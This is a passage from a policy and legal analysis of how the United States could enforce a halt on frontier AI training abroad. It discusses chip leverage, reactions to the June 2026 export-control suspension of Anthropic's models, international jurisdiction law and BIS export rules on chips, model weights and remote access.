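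Applied to AI, the argument depends on a chain of reactions to a cutoff. Until one happens, a European bank can ignore the risk and buy the best American model. A cutoff gives the bank a reason to pay for a second supplier and its government a reason to subsidise one. The new supplier improves as it gains money and customers, so the next cutoff does less harm. The June order at least started this process. In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, Birchall (2026) quotes Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, as saying that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that the United States could simply cut off access.

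A government may have lost its leverage by the time it most needs to enforce a halt order. If Washington uses that leverage in trade disputes or quarrels with particular companies, a host state might no longer depend on American chips when a truly dangerous project appears there. This is more a reason to save the leverage for emergencies than a reason never to use it.

The chip industry may offer an early example. According to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter, US controls on chipmaking equipment were leading Samsung and SK Hynix to approve Chinese toolmakers as suppliers for their factories in China. This is weak evidence, because a company can approve a supplier as a precaution and buy little from it.

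US partners had already objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule gave 18 close partners fairly free access to advanced American chips and capped sales to most other countries. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18. The European Commission immediately protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before most of its requirements were due to take effect, and said it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

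The episode shows that friendly governments resent being ranked. It is much weaker evidence about substitution, because the Europeans who complained were asking for more American chips, and the caps never had time to change what anyone bought.

### Reactions to the June 2026 suspension

The suspension of Anthropic's models is a better test because customers lost access, but it was short. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the government issued the order on 12 June, let some vetted users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

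In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau, who warned that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", and the British MP Al Carns, who complained that British hospitals had lost a model they were piloting. The French AI and Digital Council called for public bodies to favour European suppliers and for Europe to build its own frontier models. It warned that hosting American services in France would not stop Washington from switching them off.

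Some of the policies that commentators connected with the suspension came before it, so it cannot have caused them, although it gave them a good supporting example. The European Commission had proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, with measures on chips, AI and cloud computing, earlier in June. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was already saying that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technology behind its hospitals and power grids. Canada's national AI strategy, which promised to strengthen Canadian sovereignty, also came out before the order.

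France made the most concrete announcement. On 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said that the DGSI, the domestic intelligence service, would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision. He cited the Anthropic cutoff and said France could not "rely on the goodwill of certain partners" (Kurrant's *After The Fable 5 Cutoff, DGSI Drops Palantir For France’s ChapsVision*). But France had renewed Palantir's contract only six months earlier (Baba Aissa's 2026 *La France coupe les ponts avec Palantir*), and Palantir denied that the contract had ended.

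Haski (2026), in *La Francia prova a fare a meno della Palantir*, explains that both sides were partly right. The DGSI would eventually give the work to ChapsVision, but Palantir would continue until the French system was operational. France had wanted a domestic alternative for years, and Germany's equivalent service had already chosen ChapsVision. The suspension therefore probably affected the timing of Lecornu's statement more than France's purchasing decision.

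France's Mistral also gained attention, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, conceded that "we do not yet own the best language models", according to The Next Web. The publication put Mistral's value at about €11.7 billion and Anthropic's at roughly $965 billion. Some alternatives are not very independent either. Mistral has since expanded its partnership with Microsoft (Futurum's *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?*). Yew and colleagues describe a growing market in which companies sell governments "sovereign" clouds and models, a label that can hide continued reliance on American firms.

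Customers were more cautious than politicians. Birchall cites a survey by the cloud platform CUDO Compute in which 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work at home, but 43% said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty. Warner thought most executives still put cost and performance first after the suspension. According to HSF Kramer, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, responded to losing access by suing the US government. The lawsuit suggests that Legion wanted the American model back.

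Anthropic's results show no obvious sign that customers left. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), so it had substantial foreign business to lose. Revenue rose to $17 billion in the quarter after the suspension, although growth slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). These totals don't isolate the order's effect. Weiss Ratings notes that users had had Fable 5 for only three days, too little time to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

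The ban does not seem to have alarmed investors for long. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that it barely moved the central forecast for the company, and that most of the damage to the outlook disappeared once the government lifted the order. But Anthropic warned investors that similar restrictions could return and harm its reputation with customers (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

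By late 2026 the suspension had produced many announcements but very little visible change in supply. This is only weak evidence against the strategic argument, since nobody could have built a rival cloud or chip industry in five months. If the argument is right, the effects should appear in procurement contracts over the next few years and later in new capacity.

European researchers also disagreed about whether to build substitutes. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin told the Science Media Center that Europe needed capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like these and should secure access through contracts, tied to data centre investment and backed by threats over trade. If governments followed Röttger's advice, the United States would still have leverage, but it would have more to lose by using it.

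### How long the leverage has to last

Defenders of long-distance control can reply that a halt order does not need permanent leverage, and that China would need many years to build the chip supply chain, a task Sastry and colleagues thought would be very hard. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on advanced chips, took ASML and its partners roughly two decades to develop for mass production. Someone copying a working technology can go faster than its inventors, but probably not fast enough to matter in a halt of a year or two.

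Both chips and infrastructure are bottlenecks. Cruzes notes that operators can install computing equipment fairly quickly, while power grids, substations, cooling systems and permits take much longer. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told the Science Media Center that Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity, and that German power generation had fallen to its 1985 level.

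Leverage over finished models weakens much sooner. In an open letter against the June order, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were "only months behind the best American models". *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the government's reversal showed the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. But the controls ended after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, so the government may have lifted them because it got what it wanted.

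The reply about chips is convincing for a short halt in the near future, but less so for the many years of slowdown Lifland envisions. The leverage from chips also starts to run out when other countries begin work on substitutes, not when a government orders the halt. Suppose China needs ten years to make competitive AI chips on its own and began in earnest when Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2022. American leverage would then last until 2032. That would cover a five-year halt beginning in 2027, but one beginning in 2030 would outlast it by three years.

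### A halt that also applies at home

Foreign governments might also react differently to a safety measure that stopped American projects on the same terms. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis argues that Europeans misread the June order as a "kill switch" aimed at them. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, and American users lost access too. Christakis thinks the order mentioned only foreign nationals because export controls, the strongest tool immediately available, work that way. On this reading, the government was in substance enforcing AI safety, which Europe has long supported.

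The European reaction is still a warning. The French AI and Digital Council described the order as deliberately targeting non-US actors and as an extension of Washington's efforts to contain China. Foreign governments could see that the order said "foreign national", but they could not reliably tell what officials had intended. It was easy for them to be suspicious, because Anthropic reportedly had ninety minutes to comply, the evidence was secret and Washington had not consulted its allies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that the effect on customers abroad was the same whatever the motive.

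The June order applied to everyone in practice but only to foreigners on paper, so it was a poor test of how others would receive an even-handed halt. An order that named a dangerous training run, and stopped the American machines before the Malaysian ones, would be easier to defend. Even so, stopping every project would preserve the leading country's lead and deny those behind the chance to catch up, which is one reason Chinese officials might distrust even a sincere proposal. The legal objection would also remain until the Malaysian government agreed to the halt or ordered it under its own law.

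## What international law permits

Malaysia's objection to an American order is only partly right in law. The United States may forbid an American company to train a model in Malaysia, but it may not send marshals to shut down the machines without Malaysia's consent. Lawyers call the power to make a rule "jurisdiction to prescribe" and the power to compel obedience "jurisdiction to enforce". Governments have considerably more freedom to apply their rules to conduct abroad ("extraterritorial jurisdiction") than to enforce them there.

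### Making a rule and enforcing it

In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer responsible for its navigation, and France objected that Turkey had no authority over him. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey in 1927. The judges held that a state could not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule permitting it, but was largely free to apply its laws at home to events abroad.

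International law still bars a state from enforcing its laws in another state's territory. This ban appears in the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, a 2018 summary by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. Dodge (2018) explains in *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth)* that only the other state's consent lifts the ban.

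States' freedom to make rules has narrowed since 1927. According to Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018), in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, a state now needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it regulates. The recognised connections are territory, effects within it, the nationality of the actor or victim, protection of the state's security, and a few crimes of universal concern. Dodge, Roberts and Stephan also wrote the Restatement's chapters on jurisdiction, which are influential but not binding. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, criticises those chapters for relying too much on American law and for leaving "genuine connection" undefined.

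It is not always obvious where enforcement takes place. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court, American prosecutors had a warrant requiring Microsoft to hand over data stored in Ireland. Dodge points out that none of the foreign governments that filed briefs, including Ireland's, called this American enforcement abroad. The people who had to comply were in the United States. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China now have laws requiring their companies to produce data wherever they store it.

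By the same reasoning, a US court could order executives in the United States to have the Malaysian run stopped, even if an engineer did it over the network. American agents who broke into the cluster's systems and stopped the run themselves would have a much weaker legal justification, because they would be exercising state power over machines in Malaysia. But the comparison with Microsoft is imperfect. A halt order would shut down a site that Malaysian officials approved, so Malaysia might protest even though Ireland did not.

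### Territory and effects

Territory is the least disputed basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate people, property and conduct within its borders. In *American Banana v. United Fruit* (1909), one American company accused another of using Costa Rican soldiers to seize its plantation. The US Supreme Court refused to apply American competition law, because whether an act is lawful normally depends on the law of the place where it happens. Malaysia therefore has authority over the cluster, and the United States has authority over instructions the parent company sends from its headquarters.

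Some territorial links are too weak to justify applying a country's law. Ryngaert doubts that US law covers a foreign payment just because a bank clears the dollars in New York. Dodge, in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, goes further and considers sanctions unlawful if they have no other connection to the United States. An electricity bill that the Malaysian subsidiary paid in dollars would be a poor reason to apply US law to the training run, while an email from the American headquarters ordering engineers to restart the run would be a much better one.

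A state may also regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. In a leading example, *Chua Han Mow v. United States* (1984), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld a Malaysian citizen's conviction for heroin offences, although all of his own acts had taken place in Malaysia. Chua had intended to cause harm in the United States, and the heroin had arrived there.

The case also shows how much the United States depended on Malaysia. Malaysian police arrested Chua, and Malaysia extradited him in November 1979, more than six years after the first American charges. A government can still punish a heroin dealer after a delay that long, but it would be far too late to stop a training run.

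The effects principle is hard to apply to a training run in progress, because the harm is only a possibility and may depend on what someone later does with the model. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, published in 1987, covered conduct abroad that has "or is intended to have" a substantial effect. The 2018 version refers only to conduct that has such an effect. Even the older wording would help a government little, because the developer presumably does not intend a disaster.

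The US case against Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei, shows how a long chain of causes weakens a claim to jurisdiction. Prosecutors charged her over a meeting with a British bank in Hong Kong, apparently on the theory that what she told the bank led its American subsidiary to process payments that breached US sanctions. Dodge, who gave evidence on this point in the Canadian extradition proceedings, doubts that the meeting caused the payments or that they had a substantial effect in the United States.

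A government could reply that waiting for a catastrophic model's effects defeats the purpose of regulating it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have a duty under human rights law to address the threat from AI, partly on precautionary grounds, and that this duty can justify restrictions challenged under international law. The duty would also require states to cooperate with each other, which suggests that the government should ask Malaysia first. The precautionary argument seems reasonable for a severe and well-documented danger, but courts have not established it as a basis for regulating a foreign training run. The effects principle gives much stronger support to an order to withdraw a finished model once people are using it, for example, to attack American hospitals.

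### Citizens, parent companies and subsidiaries

A state's claim to regulate people abroad is strongest over its own citizens. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld fines against an American living in Paris who had ignored two summonses to testify at a criminal trial in Washington. He was fined $30,000 for each refusal. The court saw no question of international law when a country imposed duties on its own citizen. Officials collected the money by seizing Blackmer's property in the United States, so they didn't need to enforce the fines in France.

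The American parent company, its American directors and American engineers in Kuala Lumpur are in much the same position as Blackmer, although the US government could not arrest the engineers there without Malaysian help. The London researchers come under US nationality jurisdiction only if they are American.

Jurisdiction over a foreign subsidiary is harder to justify, because a company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. In the *Barcelona Traction* case (1970), the International Court of Justice refused to let Belgium bring a claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company. The case was about which state may protect a company, but European governments later applied its reasoning to which state may regulate one.

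In June 1982, President Reagan extended controls on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union to foreign companies under American ownership or control. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) rejected this as an attempt to impose American nationality on European companies. That September, a court in The Hague considered the same controls in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982) and ordered Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of an American group, to deliver equipment destined for the Soviet Union that it had refused to deliver.

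An order to the Malaysian subsidiary would face the same objection. The United States would do better to order the American parent to use its votes, managers and passwords to stop the run. The practical result might be the same, and Malaysia could still complain about it, but the legal duty would fall on an American company. This approach fails if the parent sells the subsidiary or loses control of it.

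### State security and universal crimes

The protective principle allows a state to regulate foreigners abroad who threaten its security or a few other basic interests. The Restatement's examples, as reproduced in *United States v. Campbell* in the online casebook H2O, include espionage, certain acts of terrorism, counterfeiting the state's currency and falsifying official documents. In Chua's case, the Ninth Circuit accepted this principle as a second justification because drug smuggling undermines a country's control of its borders.

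Under the Restatement, the protective principle covers conduct "directed against" the state. A developer trying to finish a commercial model is not directing anything at the United States, even if the training run could threaten the country far more than counterfeit money does. The European Communities noted in 1982 that the principle is also traditionally limited to acts that developed legal systems generally recognise as crimes, and training a large model is an ordinary business activity in most of the world. If several countries made unlicensed frontier training a crime, the American claim would become much stronger.

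The government's stated reason also matters. The European Communities dismissed the protective principle in the pipeline dispute partly because the United States had issued the controls for foreign policy reasons and had not invoked national security. A halt order would need a security finding, preferably with evidence that other governments could examine. States have considerable latitude in defining their security interests, but a World Trade Organization panel held in 2019 that they must do so in good faith and may not relabel trade interests as security. Officials would therefore damage their legal case if they offered to drop a halt order in exchange for a trade concession.

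The universality principle lets any state prosecute certain crimes without a connection to the people or the place, but the list of crimes is too short to help governments reach AI projects abroad. According to H2O's *United States v. Yunis*, even drug trafficking is not on it. *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction* (2025) traces the principle from piracy to the slave trade and, in the late twentieth century, to human rights offences. The best-known example is Israel's 1961 prosecution of Adolf Eichmann for his role in the Holocaust, one of the cases included in *Universal Jurisdiction* by the human rights group CJA.

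States could achieve part of the same result by treaty. An international drugs convention would have required Malaysia to prosecute Chua if it had refused to extradite him. A similar treaty on dangerous AI training would oblige a host state to act only if that state had signed it.

### When both states have a claim

Malaysia keeps its claim even when the United States also has a valid one. The 1987 Restatement required a state with a valid claim to consider whether using it was reasonable, given the other country's interests. The 2018 version dropped this as a rule of international law because it found too little support in what states do. Ryngaert agrees about the evidence but argues that broader principles, such as non-intervention and proportionality, still limit a state that overreaches.

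American courts have allowed considerable overlap between US and foreign regulation. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the Supreme Court applied US competition law to London reinsurers that British law already regulated. Malaysia's approval of the training run would therefore not be enough to defeat an American order in a US court. The approval would make a diplomatic protest more likely and, where a reasonableness test applied, would weigh against the order.

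### Rules that follow chips and technology

Many of the chips in the Malaysian cluster probably depend on American designs or manufacturing equipment. Washington could try to base jurisdiction on that connection rather than on the operator's nationality. On the same principle, the foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to certain foreign-made goods because their makers used American technology. Voetelink (2022) describes the United States as the state most active in imposing export controls on foreigners who operate wholly abroad.

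In 1982, the European Communities objected to US pipeline controls and rejected the idea that US authority follows American goods and technology abroad. "Goods and technology do not have any nationality," they wrote, citing decisions from Hong Kong and Antwerp that US authority ends once American goods are unloaded in another country. They also objected to contracts in which foreign buyers promised to follow US export rules, because a company could bind itself by such a promise but could not waive its own government's right to object. The United States eventually withdrew the controls.

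Allied governments reacted differently forty years later, when Washington used the same kind of rule in October 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Dodge observes that China protested but Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands did not. The lack of protest matters because customary international law develops from what states do and accept as lawful.

Dodge still sees a serious question about whether the rule is lawful, since the origin of technology is not one of the traditional bases for jurisdiction. That caution seems right. Allies who kept quiet may have supported the policy or wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington without accepting the legal claim. The best defence of the rule is the protective principle, which is more convincing for chips that can train a dangerous model than for ordinary consumer electronics.

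A halt order based on the chips' origin would also go further than a ban on selling them. Export controls usually set conditions on a transfer, but here the United States would be telling a foreign company what it may do with machines it already owns and has installed in another country.

The table applies each basis to the opening example.

| Basis for a US order | The developer's cluster in Malaysia | Rented machines in Europe |
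|---|---|---|
| Territory | Covers instructions sent from the US; Malaysia has authority over the site | Covers instructions sent from the US; the European host has authority over the site |
| Effects | Weak until harm in the US has occurred or is close | Weak until harm in the US has occurred or is close |
| Nationality | Strong for the American parent; disputed for the Malaysian subsidiary | Strong for the American customer; covers the provider only if it is American |
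| State security | Arguable with evidence of a grave threat | Arguable with evidence of a grave threat |
| Universality | None | None |
| Origin of the chips | Disputed, especially for chips already installed | Disputed, and European governments rejected it in 1982 |

### What Congress would have to write

Even where international law allows an order, American judges may find that Congress has not authorised it. They presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court used this presumption to reject a securities fraud claim by investors who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia. *Blackmer* shows that the presumption also applies to Americans abroad. Congress can regulate them there, but it must make clear that it is doing so.

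One of the drug laws in Chua's case is a useful model because Congress stated in it that it was intended to cover acts committed outside US territory. The conspiracy laws had no such wording, but the Ninth Circuit inferred that Congress meant them to have the same reach. Relying on inference would be riskier now, because the Supreme Court has become stricter about this since 2010.

A halt statute would need to state that it covers training outside the United States and specify which people and companies it binds, presumably including American citizens and companies wherever they are. If Congress also wanted to bind foreign subsidiaries, it should say so explicitly and expect protests. It could separately require American parent companies to stop training runs at any company they control. A court might treat that as a domestic rule, since the parent makes its decisions in the United States.

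Vague wording would make a halt statute easier to challenge in court. The emergency economic powers law covers people and property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which Dodge reads as incorporating the limits of international law. A halt statute that used the same phrase would let a developer reopen every argument about nationality and effects. Judges also prefer interpretations that avoid a conflict with international law. If Congress is explicit, however, they will apply the statute even when it breaches international law, and the United States is then responsible to the other country for the breach.

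### Europe's claim through its market

The EU regulates foreign developers through their access to European customers. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) lists access to domestic markets among the usual grounds for applying rules abroad. The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is established. The Act can also apply when only a system's output reaches Europe. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes the Act's explanation that it should cover providers in other countries when "the output produced by those systems is intended to be used in the Union".

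This is a fairly secure legal basis, because the developer has chosen to do business in Europe and can avoid the rules by staying out. But because the rules depend on that choice, they give the EU little power over a training run. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the American developer finished its run in Malaysia and then sold the model in Europe, European regulators could demand information about it and, in serious cases, order it off the market. If the developer kept the model for its own research, the EU would have very little to regulate.

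The United States could use its own market in the same way, by banning the sale of any model that a company trained in defiance of a halt order. Dodge cites Ruys and Ryngaert's work on sanctions, which found that international law gives foreigners no right to economic access to the United States. A market ban is therefore much easier to defend than an order to a Malaysian company. It would reduce the reward for finishing the training run without making the run illegal in Malaysia.

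### Data centres at sea and in orbit

A data centre on a ship would still be subject to national law. On the high seas, a ship is normally under the exclusive authority of the state whose flag it flies. If the developer put its chips on a Panamanian ship, Panama would take the place of Malaysia in the worked case, and US officials would generally need Panama's consent to board. The United States could still give orders to the American owner. Later treaties reversed the result in the *Lotus* case, so only the flag state or the accused sailor's own country may now prosecute after a collision on the high seas.

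A coastal state has more authority closer to land. Its sovereignty covers the sea up to 12 nautical miles from its coast, and it controls artificial islands and many fixed installations up to 200 nautical miles out. A ship that enters port for repairs is also in the port state's territory. A ship without nationality has less protection than one with a lenient flag state, because any country's navy may stop and board it.

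Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it in orbit. Only a launching state may register the satellite, meaning a state that launches it or arranges the launch, or one whose territory or facilities the launch uses. A developer therefore cannot simply pick a lenient registry, as a shipowner often can. The treaty also requires states to authorise and continuously supervise what their own companies do in space. The United States would thus have a duty to supervise an American developer's orbital data centre, even if another launching state had registered it. It has no comparable duty to supervise the cluster in Malaysia.

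## Export controls on chips, models and remote access

Until Congress passes a halt statute, the nearest substitute is export control law, which officials can use within hours. Export controls govern transfers, so they work well for keeping chips and model weights from leaving the country. They are poorly suited to stopping a company from continuing to train on machines it has already installed in Malaysia, because that training may not involve a transfer.

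The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

### How the rules attach to an item

BIS can control an item only if the item is subject to the EAR. The EAR cover items in the United States and items of American origin anywhere in the world. They also cover a product made abroad if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value, normally 25%. Under the foreign direct product rule, they cover some foreign products that contain no American parts.

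Even when an item is subject to the EAR, a licence can be required only if someone takes an action that the EAR regulate. An export takes the item out of the United States, and a re-export takes it from one foreign country to another. A "transfer (in-country)" is a change of user or use within a single foreign country. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Whether any of these actions needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its user and its intended use.

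Nvidia might design an AI chip in California, have it made in Taiwan and sell it to a data centre in Malaysia. Even if the chip never enters the United States, the foreign direct product rule covers it because it depends on American technology. The sale needs a licence if BIS requires one for sending that kind of chip to Malaysia or for selling to that buyer. If the owner later ships the chip to Indonesia, that is a re-export, and the same test applies to the new destination and recipient.

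US authority over model weights is usually easy to establish. Weights on a server in California are in the United States, so copying them to Kuala Lumpur is an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the part of an AI model that best fits export controls. But an item without its own entry on the control list normally needs no licence for export to a country like Malaysia, and weights had an entry for less than two years.

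Export controls fit rented computing capacity badly, because the customer receives results and never takes possession of a chip. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that view, when the developer in the worked case rents machines in Europe, it exports only the weights and code it uploads.

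### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a letter immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without public rulemaking. The two models had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected users. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never used one so broadly.

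Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and the company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply.

American customers could have kept their access, but Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not reliably determine its users' nationality. According to HSF Kramer, the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data. A second such order might therefore cut off only foreigners.

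The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards and reach abilities useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

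Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign nationals on their staff and Anthropic's could use it too. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 started to return the next day. Anthropic had promised to give federal officials new models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways around safeguards.

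The order's legal force seems to have mattered. Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, but it complied the same evening once refusal could bring criminal penalties. Complying was also technically simple, because the company could shut Fable off itself, and defiance could have disrupted its planned share sale. A company with its most valuable run half finished on a foreign subsidiary's machines would have more to gain from refusing.

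The order did not stop any training, but its ban on foreign employees could affect the company's research. Rozenshtein warned that such a ban could keep out some of the people needed to fix the problems that worried the government. For the same reason, a long ban could considerably slow a training run in California, though that was not the ban's purpose.

### Whether the order was lawful

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an EAR provision on exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the second ground had some factual basis, given the models' reported abilities,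 but knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

It is also unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. The EAR define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and according to Mayer Brown the letter did not identify that item. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's output could qualify, since instructions for a cyberattack could count as information needed to use controlled attack software. That might justify controlling dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

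The June letter's weakest point was its assumption that remote use of a model is an export. BIS had said for years that foreigners who use American software over a network, without receiving the code, are not receiving an export. When a customer in Paris sends a question to a model and gets an answer, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that such letters did not need their review, according to S&P Global (2026). The lack of review lets Commerce issue these letters quickly, but a court might see it as a defect.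 No court ruled on this, because Commerce withdrew the order soon after Legion sued and Anthropic never brought its own challenge.

A halt order sent in the same form would avoid some of these problems, because sending weights to a foreign subsidiary is much more plainly an export than answering a question from a user in Paris. But it would face a worse problem at home. When American engineers train a model on American machines, they export nothing, so BIS would have no transfer to forbid. Even the domestic part of a halt would therefore need a different law.

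### The rule of November 2026

Since November 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, and to their subsidiaries, even if the chips are going to a third country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that this was still the law. It also said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

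Such companies could still rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, therefore applies the headquarters test to a data centre's customers. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that the data centre, wherever it is, will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company from one of these countries. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

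BIS regulates the chips according to whom the data centre will serve, but it still does not regulate the rental of their computing power. Much of its old position on cloud computing therefore remains.

A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip first sold in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and so scores roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s.

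The threshold of about 760 H100s is small by the standards of frontier training. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, or about 400 trillion operations per second each, that many chips would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations, a scale that US rules have used to identify the largest models. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, about 26 times the threshold, would take less than five months.

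According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. The usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply, so a controlled chip stays controlled inside a foreign-made server.

The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips to serve local banks and later rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese developer, that change is a transfer that needs a licence, even if the current owner took no part in the original purchase. This is the most useful part of the rule for a halt order, because it gives BIS a claim over chips already installed abroad.

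Data centres that were already serving such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS is thus threatening to restrict their chip deliveries, which will worry operators much more if they plan to expand than if they already have all the machines they need. Morrison Foerster thinks several of BIS's claims about these existing arrangements could be challenged.

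The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. BIS says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

### Two gaps for a halt order

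BIS wrote the rule to limit what Chinese companies can rent, and an American developer under a halt order passes its headquarters test in every country. The developer's Malaysian subsidiary has an American parent, so it can keep its cluster and receive more chips, provided the supplier reports them. The European cloud provider can also keep renting to it. If the developer moved its headquarters to Malaysia, it would lose the exemption and need a licence for every new shipment. The rule therefore discourages a company from leaving the United States but does little to stop an American company from training abroad.

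The rule also left a gap by deleting entry 4E091, the control-list category for the weights of advanced AI models. BIS had never enforced the rule that created the entry, so the deletion changed little in practice. Still, no published control now specifically prevents a developer from copying a half-trained frontier model to its subsidiary in Malaysia.

BIS could partly fill both gaps with individual letters. The table compares the published rules with what a letter might add in the worked case.

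| Part of the project | Published rules, December 2026 | What a letter could add |
|---|---|---|
| Weights still in the United States | No entry of their own | A licence requirement for sending them abroad or giving them to foreign staff |
| Weights already in Malaysia | No entry of their own | A licence requirement for passing them to another country or user |
| Chips installed in Malaysia | The American-owned subsidiary may keep using them | A licence requirement for a new user or use; doubtful for training that merely continues |
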